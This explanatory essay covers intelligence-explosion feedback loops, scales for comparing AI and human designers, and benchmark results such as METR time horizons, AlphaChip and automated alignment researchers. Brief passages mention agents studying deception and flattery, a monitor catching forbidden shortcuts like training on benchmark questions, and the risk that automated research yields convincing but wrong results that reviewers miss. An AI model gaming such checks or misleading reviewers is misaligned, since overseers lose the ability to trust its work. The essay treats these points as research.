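If a shortage of chips holds up the software loop, AI could help to design and make more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software helps people design chips, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

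In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues call simple, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. So AI would not have to surpass people at most hardware research, or even be able to do it. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's condition on capability and shares its weakness, which is that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

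Although the hardware loops are slower, they may be better able to sustain an acceleration. The next table combines rough durations from Ord and from Chan and colleagues with the odds in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*

| Loop | Time for one round | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Seconds to months | About 50% |
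| Chip technology | Years, or decades for a new way of printing chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% |

The software loop consists of many loops of different lengths. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the program that gives it tools and manages its work) in seconds, but Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Loops that change the model itself take months.

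At the slow end, he estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest details on today's chips, would take decades. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but engineers would still have to build the machines, install them in factories and wait for the first chips.

If a round of chip production takes two years, three rounds fit within the six-year forecast. By Ord's theorem, growth that depends on those rounds can't reach a true singularity, so the forecast date is better read as a time by which growth would be extremely fast.

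The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on whether better software alone can sustain it. If so, better chips would only add to the acceleration. Tadepalli's central estimates put software just above the threshold, but they are uncertain enough that it could fall short. The feedback loop would then need better chips too, and would grow at the pace of the factories, as the reaction in Fermi's reactor grew at the pace of its delayed neutrons. An AI a thousand times better than people at designing chips would shorten the wait for a design, but building the factory would take as long as before unless AI also learned to build factories faster.

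## On what scale can one designer be far better than another?

An AI that is "a thousand times better than people at designing chips" might design a given chip in a thousandth of the time, or it might design chips that run a thousand times as fast. It could do either without the other. Any relative threshold, such as "ten times as good as the best human", therefore needs a scale, and so does Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it compares the sizes of gains in design ability.

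Ranking designers shows who is better than whom, but not by how much. Comparing the gaps between them requires a scale with equal intervals, like Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Calling one designer twice as good as another also requires a meaningful zero. Water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. Thermodynamics eventually gave physicists a true zero for temperature. The essay *General capability* suggests that AI researchers may be waiting for a similar theory of intelligence, and that their present measurements are only "numerical gestures" towards it.

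Design ability should be easier to measure than intelligence, because designs have measurable properties such as weight, price and speed. But most designs have to meet several goals, and a designer can be better than another at meeting some of them and worse at meeting others.

### Designs with several goals

Suppose two engineers design heat sinks, the blocks of metal fins that carry heat away from a chip. Customers want a heat sink to be light and to keep the chip cool.

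| Weight | Engineer A: chip's temperature above the room | Engineer B: chip's temperature above the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 g | 60°C | 50°C |
| 200 g | 40°C | 35°C |
| 400 g | 30°C | no design |

One design "Pareto-dominates" another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Each of B's two heat sinks dominates A's heat sink of the same weight. But A's heaviest heat sink cools better than either of B's, so neither engineer's range dominates the other's. A satellite builder would probably prefer B, and a maker of desktop computers might prefer A.

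Dominance also doesn't measure how much better one design is than another. A heat sink dominates an otherwise identical rival whether it is one gram lighter or half the weight. Dominance becomes rarer as engineers add goals such as price, noise and reliability, because a design can't dominate a rival if it is worse on even one goal.

Hypervolume is one way to score a range of trade-offs with a single number. The engineers choose a reference point that is poor on every goal, say 500 g and 80°C. On a graph of weight against temperature, each heat sink covers the rectangle between itself and that point, which contains all the combinations it beats. The hypervolume is the total area that a range covers, counting any overlap once. (With three goals it is a volume.) In B's range, the heavier design covers 300 × 45 and the lighter one adds 100 × 30, for a total of 16,500. This is 10% more than A's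 15,000.

If one range dominates another, its hypervolume is always larger, as long as the reference point is bad enough. If neither dominates, the result can depend on where that point is. If the engineers move it from 500 g to 1,000 g, A scores 40,000 and B scores 39,000. The designs are the same, but A's heavy heat sink now counts over a wider range of weights. So a 10% lead in hypervolume means little unless the customers agree on what they would accept.

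### A lead of 3% or a hundredfold

Choosing a single goal doesn't determine the scale either. Suppose a human engineer and an AI are each writing a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. The chip's hardware sets a maximum speed. For both designers, doing a hundred times as much work cuts the gap between the kernel's speed and that maximum to a tenth. The human's kernel wastes 32% of the possible speed after one day and 3.2% after 100 days. The AI works the same way but a hundred times as fast.

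| Scale | Human | AI | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed after 100 days, as a share of the maximum | 96.8% | 99.68% | 3% |
| Speed wasted after 100 days | 3.2% | 0.32% | 10-fold |
| Days needed to reach 96.8% | 100 | 1 | 100-fold |

All three rows describe the same two designers. The AI's lead in kernel speed also depends on the deadline. After one day, its kernel would be 42% faster than the human's, while its lead in time is a hundredfold whatever the deadline.

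The quality of the finished design determines how much its users benefit. If this kernel is used to train the next AI system, the hundredfold lead speeds up training by at most 3%. But quality is a poor measure of a designer's ability when designs are near a physical limit. No designer could beat the human's 100-day kernel by more than 3.3%.

The ratio of the times a human and an AI need to reach equal quality has no such ceiling, and it is closer to q, an AI worker's lead over a human researcher in the model built on Jones's equation. This measure breaks down when the AI designs something the human could never design, because the ratio is then infinite even if the new design is only slightly better. In a survey of ability measures, METR (2026) notes that the cost at a fixed quality is finite only for a system that can reach that quality. There is some evidence that new AI models can reach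 results that earlier models could hardly have reached at any cost. A comparison on an easy target would miss such an advance.

Comparing designers by time also leaves out cost. An AI that finishes in a day on 10,000 chips may cost more than an engineer who takes three months. A fair comparison includes wages, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments. Even then, which designer does better can depend on the budget. METR describes a "tortoise-hare" pattern, in which AI agents do better with a small budget and humans do better with a large one.

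To capture this pattern, METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than an AI agent. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two leading contributors' recollections and an AI model's estimates both came to about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this number very uncertain. The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

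An expenditure horizon exists only if humans outperform the AI agent at some budget. An agent that does at least as well as humans at every budget, and better at some, Pareto-dominates them, so there is no crossing point to report. METR points out that the ratio of human cost to AI cost for a fixed result is still useful in that case. This ratio is therefore a better measure of a designer far beyond human level.

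We could also count how many humans it would take to match the machine. In the kernel example, a hundred engineers could match the AI if they divided the work perfectly. If they duplicated some of each other's work, giving a λ of 0.5 in Jones's equation, it would take 10,000. If every idea depended on the one before, no number of engineers would be enough. The count therefore reflects how hard it is for people to work together as well as the machine's ability, which is an advantage when comparing an AI with a whole company.

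### How widely do people differ?

Percentiles compare a designer with other designers and don't depend on the unit of measurement. A designer whose kernels rank in the 90th percentile for speed also ranks there when the kernels are scored on how little speed they waste. But percentiles stop at 100, so they can't distinguish an AI that barely beats the best human from one that beats everyone by a factor of a thousand.

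A scale of standard deviations extends beyond the best human, but a designer's place on it depends on the unit used to measure performance. Suppose the human in the kernel example is the median engineer, and each standard deviation above the median doubles an engineer's speed. The AI works a hundred times as fast as the median engineer, which puts it 6.6 standard deviations up. If the bell curve held that far out, only one engineer in 60 billion would be as good. But the same AI is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the average if we measure the speed of the kernels that these engineers finish in 100 days. Someone who assumed a bell curve on this scale would expect to find its equal among a few hundred engineers.

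The best-known evidence of large differences between people comes from programming. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, gave twelve experienced programmers the same two problems. On one of them, the slowest person took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug the program. But the slowest finished program took only about five times as long to run as the fastest. The idea of a "tenfold programmer" comes largely from results like these.

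In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*, Prechelt (1999) argued that the famous 28:1 ratio between the slowest and fastest programmers compares people who worked under different conditions, and that two extreme individuals are poor evidence about everybody else. In a larger collection of experiments, the slowest quarter of programmers rarely took more than four times as long as the fastest quarter.

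In *Peopleware* (1987), Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister found a tenfold gap between the best and the worst in their programming contests, but the best were only about two and a half times as good as the median. Two programmers from the same company also tended to do about equally well, although they worked separately, so some of the gap may come from workplaces. In *The End to the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2019), Nichols analysed ten programs by each of 494 students and found that about half of the variation in the time taken was between programs by the same student. A person who is ten times as fast on one task may therefore be much closer to average on the next.

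These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the gap between the best and the worst grows with the size of the group. Suppose again that each standard deviation doubles a programmer's speed:

| Comparison | Typical ratio of speeds |
| --- | --- |
| Middle of the faster half against middle of the slower half | 2.5 |
| Fastest of 12 against slowest of 12 | 10 |
| Fastest of 1,000 against the median | 9 |
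| Fastest of 1,000 against slowest of 1,000 | 90 |

The gap within the same population can be tenfold, or much larger or smaller, depending on whom one compares. This matters for Good's argument because its baseline is the best individual. An AI ten times as fast as the median programmer would barely beat the best of a thousand programmers.

### Contests and Elo ratings

Some qualities of a design, such as how pleasant a program is to use, have no obvious unit. People can still choose between two designs, and Elo ratings turn many such choices into a scale with distances. Underneath is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength. The odds that one competitor beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a designer with ten times a rival's strength should win ten contests for every one it loses. Elo ratings use the logarithm of strength:

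Elo lead = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(ratio of strengths)

A tenfold ratio is a lead of 400 points, and a hundredfold ratio is a lead of 800. These leads measure how often a designer wins, not by how much. The AI's 100-day kernel is 3% faster than the human's. If the two are entered in a contest, small timing errors might let the human win once in 100 rounds, which gives the AI a lead of about 800 points. With better clocks, the human might win once in 10,000 rounds, and the same 3% difference would give a lead of about 1,600 points. If the human never won, the lead would be infinite.

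Designs with several goals can also defeat the Elo model altogether. Suppose that judges prefer whichever of two designs is better on more of three goals:

| Design | Weight | Price | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | best | second | worst |
| Y | worst | best | second |
| Z | second | worst | best |

Suppose judges compare designs X, Y and Z, and the better design on two of price, speed and weight wins. Y beats X on price and speed, Z beats Y on weight and speed, and X beats Z on weight and price. No set of ratings can reproduce these results, because Y would need a higher rating than X, Z a higher rating than Y, and X a higher rating than Z. The judges can still calculate Elo ratings from enough contests, but the ratings would then depend on which rivals each design was compared with.

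### METR's time horizon

The time horizon places AI systems and tasks on the same scale, with human working time as the unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, introduced it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. Their average time, among those who succeed, becomes the length of the task. For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
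2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's readings rose quickly in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours. METR included a notice with the new reading: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

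This ceiling came from the tasks rather than the systems. To locate a system's horizon, METR needs tasks the system usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Errors in task lengths also tend to raise the estimated horizons of the strongest systems. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might lower the best 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

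METR raised the ceiling in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new measurements, which include far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But longer tasks can only postpone the problem, because METR would have to wait a year to time people on a one-year task.

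A horizon also doesn't measure how far a system surpasses humans. A system with a 16-hour horizon may fail many tasks that people do in an hour. The ratio between two systems' horizons is easier to interpret, but it differs from the ratio of their odds of success. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average curve for METR's original tasks implies that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with 100 times another's horizon would then have about 54 times its odds of success on any given task.

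On the same curve, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of less than five minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more very short tasks and be very sensitive to broken tasks.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Some tasks may have no meaningful horizon. OpenAI found that in one set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR excludes a set of tasks from its main comparison if, for most models, doubling a task's length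 multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. METR acknowledges the first problem. It says that its human times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project, so a 16-hour task might take an insider much less time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. Research inside AI companies is more relevant to an argument about machines that design machines, but those companies choose which data to publish.

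A horizon doesn't include cost either. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. If a company could recognise failures for free and every new attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would need two attempts on average, at 6% of the human cost. But METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying doesn't fix every failure. Ord warns that if costs grow faster than horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from spending more, and the best systems become less competitive with people.

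### What survives a change of scale

Lee's figures show that the same progress can look very different on different scales. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, which was two months older. The horizon therefore grew by as many hours in those two months as in the whole earlier history of AI, but this was just one doubling, compared with nine and a half between GPT-3.5 and the previous leader. *General capability* argues that nobody knows which scale is right, contrasting the exponential curve of METR's horizons with the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index, another overall measure of AI progress.

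In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord makes the same point about chess programs, whose linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in strength. For example, a gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's strength by 1.33 every year. Returns can also increase on one scale and diminish on another, and it is unclear whether either scale is correct.

He then asks which claims about an intelligence explosion would survive a switch from a measure A to its logarithm:

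| Growth of A | Growth of log A |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential | Linear |
| Doubly exponential (the exponent itself grows exponentially) | Exponential |
| Infinite by a certain date | Infinite by the same date |

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If growth reaches a singularity on one measure, it reaches one on any similar measure, and on the same date, though it may be faster than exponential on only one of them. His two conditions for a singularity therefore still apply if we switch to a similar measure, since one concerns only generation times and the other requires only that ability grow without limit.

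Unfortunately, this helps least in judging whether a real loop is accelerating, which is the most important question in practice. Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on what is doubling. The growth models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, so a doubling always means twice as many AI workers on the same chips. The condition that r is above 1 therefore has a fixed meaning in those models, but a model of intelligence itself would have no such unit.

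Even a singularity can be an artefact of the scale if two measures are not similar. Suppose a system does one-hour jobs and its reliability rises by one percentage point a month. Engineers often use another measure, the mean time between failures:

| Month | Jobs done correctly | Mean time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
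| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column reaches infinity in month 10 only because the system has stopped making mistakes on these jobs. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description became infinite. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates, while the infinity at the centre did not.

He considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar to the mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of METR's kind at any length with perfect reliability. It might still be worse than people at learning from experience or having original ideas, and a later system might do much harder tasks of the same kind with less computing power. Efficiency could also be misleading, because an AI with unlimited efficiency might solve every problem whose answers a program can check and still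 do badly where success is a matter of judgement.

An infinite horizon would not necessarily speed up the improvement loop either. As Ord points out, the horizon measures duration, not speed, so it could grow without limit while each new generation of AI took as long to build as the last.

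## How do AI systems compare with human designers in tests?

By late 2026, AI systems had beaten skilled people by wide margins in some design tests and lost clearly in others. Their largest leads came on tasks where a program could score every attempt, such as making a piece of code run faster. They did worst when they had to work out what a good answer looked like. Nearly all the tests measure a single improvement, like the contest between system B and its engineers, so even a huge lead does not show whether the winner could go on to improve its own successor.

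### Arranging the blocks on a chip

One of the most disputed comparisons concerns macro placement, which is arranging large blocks such as memories and processor cores on a chip. A good layout keeps the wires short, saves power and lets signals arrive on time. Google's researchers trained a system, which Google now calls AlphaChip, to place the blocks one by one. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared its layouts with those of human experts and two older programs. In a 2021 *Nature* article, the researchers claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

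Critics argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods, such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones to keep. A 2022 study inside Google claimed that a properly written version of simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) also tested Google's claims on public chip designs. AlphaChip's creators objected that these tests left out pre-training on other chips, used too little computing power and outdated chip technologies, and might have stopped training too early.

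Cheng and colleagues revised their study in late 2025 to answer these objections. They used the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice as many rounds as Google suggests, and added more recent chip technology. For the two larger of their three designs, human experts' layouts beat AlphaChip's in five of six cases. Here are the results for one of these, a processor with four cores:

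| Method | AlphaChip's own score (lower is better) | Wire length relative to AlphaChip | Total lateness of signals | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip | 0.97 | 100% | 1,487 ns | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 87% | 3,013 ns | 11 hours |
| Commercial program | 1.02 | 70% | 356 ns | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 78% | 322 ns | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip learns from a quick estimate of a layout's quality, which a program can compute for every attempt, but a better score didn't reliably mean a better chip. The estimate combines wire length, density and congestion, and the human layout scored worst of the four. Yet once a commercial design tool had connected all the wires, the human layout had 22% less wire than AlphaChip's, and its signals were late by less than a quarter as much.

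This doesn't settle how well AlphaChip works at Google. Cheng and colleagues left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program, because they wanted to test the original claim. They also report that Google still hasn't released all the data and code behind the *Nature* article, so the original results can't be fully reproduced. But *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert quality as a goal for this kind of system.

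Even if AlphaChip clearly beat human designers, the gain would be a one-time improvement. Its layouts could lead to better chips for training AI, but they wouldn't make AlphaChip better at designing the next layout.

### Kernels, circuits and data centres

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs. It picks a program that has done well so far, has the model propose a change, then runs and scores the new version. The best versions become starting points for further changes. Google has applied it to several parts of its own computing systems:

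- **Scheduling:** a rule for assigning work to machines in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind (2025).
- **Kernels:** a new way of dividing up the matrix multiplications used to train Google's Gemini models made one kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).
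- **Circuits:** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Google has since built a circuit AlphaEvolve proposed into the next generation of TPUs, its own AI chips.
- **Memory:** in two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months.

Most of these cases compare the AI's design with one already in use at Google, rather than with the work of engineers competing under the same conditions. Google also chose which results to publish. The gains are real improvements on good human work, but they don't show how much further the engineers could have got with another few months.

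AlphaEvolve's improvements feed back into AI development, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving contributes very little to the next round of improvements, although many such gains could add up.

People still do an important part of the design work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), users supply a description of the algorithm and hardware, a starting program and a way to check and score the results. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote and tested code for a kernel-writing contest while people defined the goal and decided which results to accept. When progress stalled, people also switched between GPT and Claude models or told the agents to debate the problem.

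AI agents often stall. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) found that strong coding agents improve kernels quickly at first, then get stuck well below the level of expert-written code. They got further with a supervising agent that reorganises the team whenever progress stops. With a larger budget, the team beat a kernel from FlashInfer, a library that companies use to run language models, by an average factor of 1.21 across 47 workloads. These results come from only two runs of each main experiment. *CAKE* (2026) reports that an agent started from a different FlashInfer kernel and cut its running time by 18–23%.

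AI systems can also write design tools, such as the algorithms that lay out chips. In *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 modified placement algorithms, and the resulting layouts had estimated wire lengths 1.6% to 4% shorter than those of DREAMPlace, a program written by people. When GPT-5.5 worked through the coding tool Codex, its algorithms did worse than DREAMPlace on four of five chips, once by 90%. These figures count only the best of every 16 attempts, and the AlphaChip dispute suggests that estimated wire length is a poor substitute for testing the finished chip.

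There is less evidence about other branches of engineering. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark that tests language models on engineering design. A good score on such a benchmark would show that a model can meet a specification. To show that it outperforms human engineers, researchers would also have to give engineers the same specifications, simulators and deadlines.

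### Races against the clock

RE-Bench (2024), by Wijk and colleagues at METR, tested humans and AI agents on designing AI itself, giving both the same tasks and the same amount of time. Its seven tasks are problems in AI research engineering, such as speeding up a kernel, and a program scores the solutions. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which both sides could divide among several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans, and one wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did, but the agents benefited less from extra time.

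These agents used models from 2024, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the result is an example of METR's "tortoise-hare" pattern. The way scores rise with time is better evidence of an ability to keep improving than the score after two hours. Even so, the agent is repeatedly improving one solution while the agent itself stays the same.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

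Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, which seems fair for a task of this kind. But it doesn't make Mythos Preview thirteen times as good a designer as the researcher. The human figure is what one person can do in about a working day, not the best that a person or team could do in a month. The starting code must also have been far from optimal, since one person could make it four times as fast so quickly. Agents that started from FlashInfer's carefully written kernels made them only about a fifth faster.

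The rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude models improved rapidly at this task. It doesn't show how much of that improvement was Claude's own work, because people were still directing the development of new models. Every model also began with the same code, so none had to improve on the previous model's work. Anthropic ran the test on its own models and reported the results.

### Automated alignment researchers

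Anthropic has also tested Claude on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

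If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger version. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, for which benchmarks already exist. For each of these failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

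1. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
3. The agent trains a small model with the method for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent starts again. This continues for up to 48 hours.

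For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

However, the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents had scores for about 150 methods per failure. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about one above. Luck can't explain the whole lead, because the agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved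 behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The scoring was also hard on untested ideas. A method from an agent or researcher scored zero unless it improved every one of three to five benchmarks without damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. A researcher who could see which benchmark was causing the problem might have fixed it in an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison with humans and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

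A fairer test of human judgement gave agents a human idea to start with. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same research survey, and those given a human idea could drop it if it didn't work. Still, Chen and colleagues detected no benefit from the human ideas, at least on problems with a clear score.

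The agents repeatedly improved the small models but did not become better researchers. The methods only had to preserve the models' general abilities, so even a perfect result would not have produced a better designer.

### Two rejected papers

In the alignment experiments, people decided in advance what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to review what the agents wrote (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They call this a "shadow evaluation". The agents can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months thinking about the question.

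Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables starts receiving a different kind of data. In each case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own running costs, chips for experiments and full internet access.

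The reviewers gave the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. But the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Before seeing the results, nine of eleven coauthors had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses sensible and similar to their own.

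The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring approaches, but chose one after five hours. The other tried six approaches in fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and then argued that the detector it was looking for couldn't exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

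To check whether this was specific to Claude, Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes. It also had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who led the project are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this might have influenced their choices. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

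The comparison also gave the humans an advantage. The original authors had months and far more computing power, and nobody measured what a good researcher could do with the same question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped, since the agents didn't use what they had and the reviewers mainly criticised their choice of experiments. This is a good explanation of why the agents failed, but we still don't know how far behind a human they were.

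### Is automatic scoring the reason?

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the human researchers in the alignment experiments and failed both shadow evaluations. The model was the same, so the explanation must lie in the tasks or in the terms of the comparison:

| | Alignment experiments | Shadow evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per problem | One paper per question |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | Written reviews from AI systems |
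| Human baseline | Untested ideas, up to 8 hours each | Months of work by a research team |
| Result | AI ahead on all seven problems | Both papers rejected |

Automatic scoring is only one of the differences. In the alignment experiments, the agents also had many more attempts and were compared with a much weaker human baseline. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers would have to give agents the same question with and without a scoring program, and give human researchers the same time and feedback.

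The experiment on weak supervisors suggests that scoring matters. The problem was open and the agents had to invent their own hypotheses, yet they did very well once people had built a way to measure progress. AlphaChip also had an automatic score, but it lost to human experts because the score was a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality.

Some problems are hard for AI even though their answers can be checked. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A program can often check whether a bug is fixed, but it may not show whether one failed attempt is closer than another, so an agent can't improve its answer step by step.

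Some evidence also suggests that AI systems are getting better at judgement. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step while working with Claude, and had various models suggest one instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had done badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is more informative, but an AI judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed.

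The different scales also exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of task, since code can run 52 times as fast but a paper's score is capped at six.

Work that is hard to score is also hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. In the shadow evaluations, experts could easily see the flaws in the agents' work. A more capable agent might write a paper that reviewers accept even though its conclusions are wrong, and the test would then overstate the agent's ability.

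### From one improvement to the next

To measure whether an AI system can keep improving, researchers would need to change the task as the system succeeds. *KernelShift* (2026) does something like this for hardware by testing how well coding agents optimise kernels for successive versions of a processor design, including new instructions that are rare in the agents' training data. Agents that did well could optimise kernels for hardware that people had written little about, but they would not have improved themselves.

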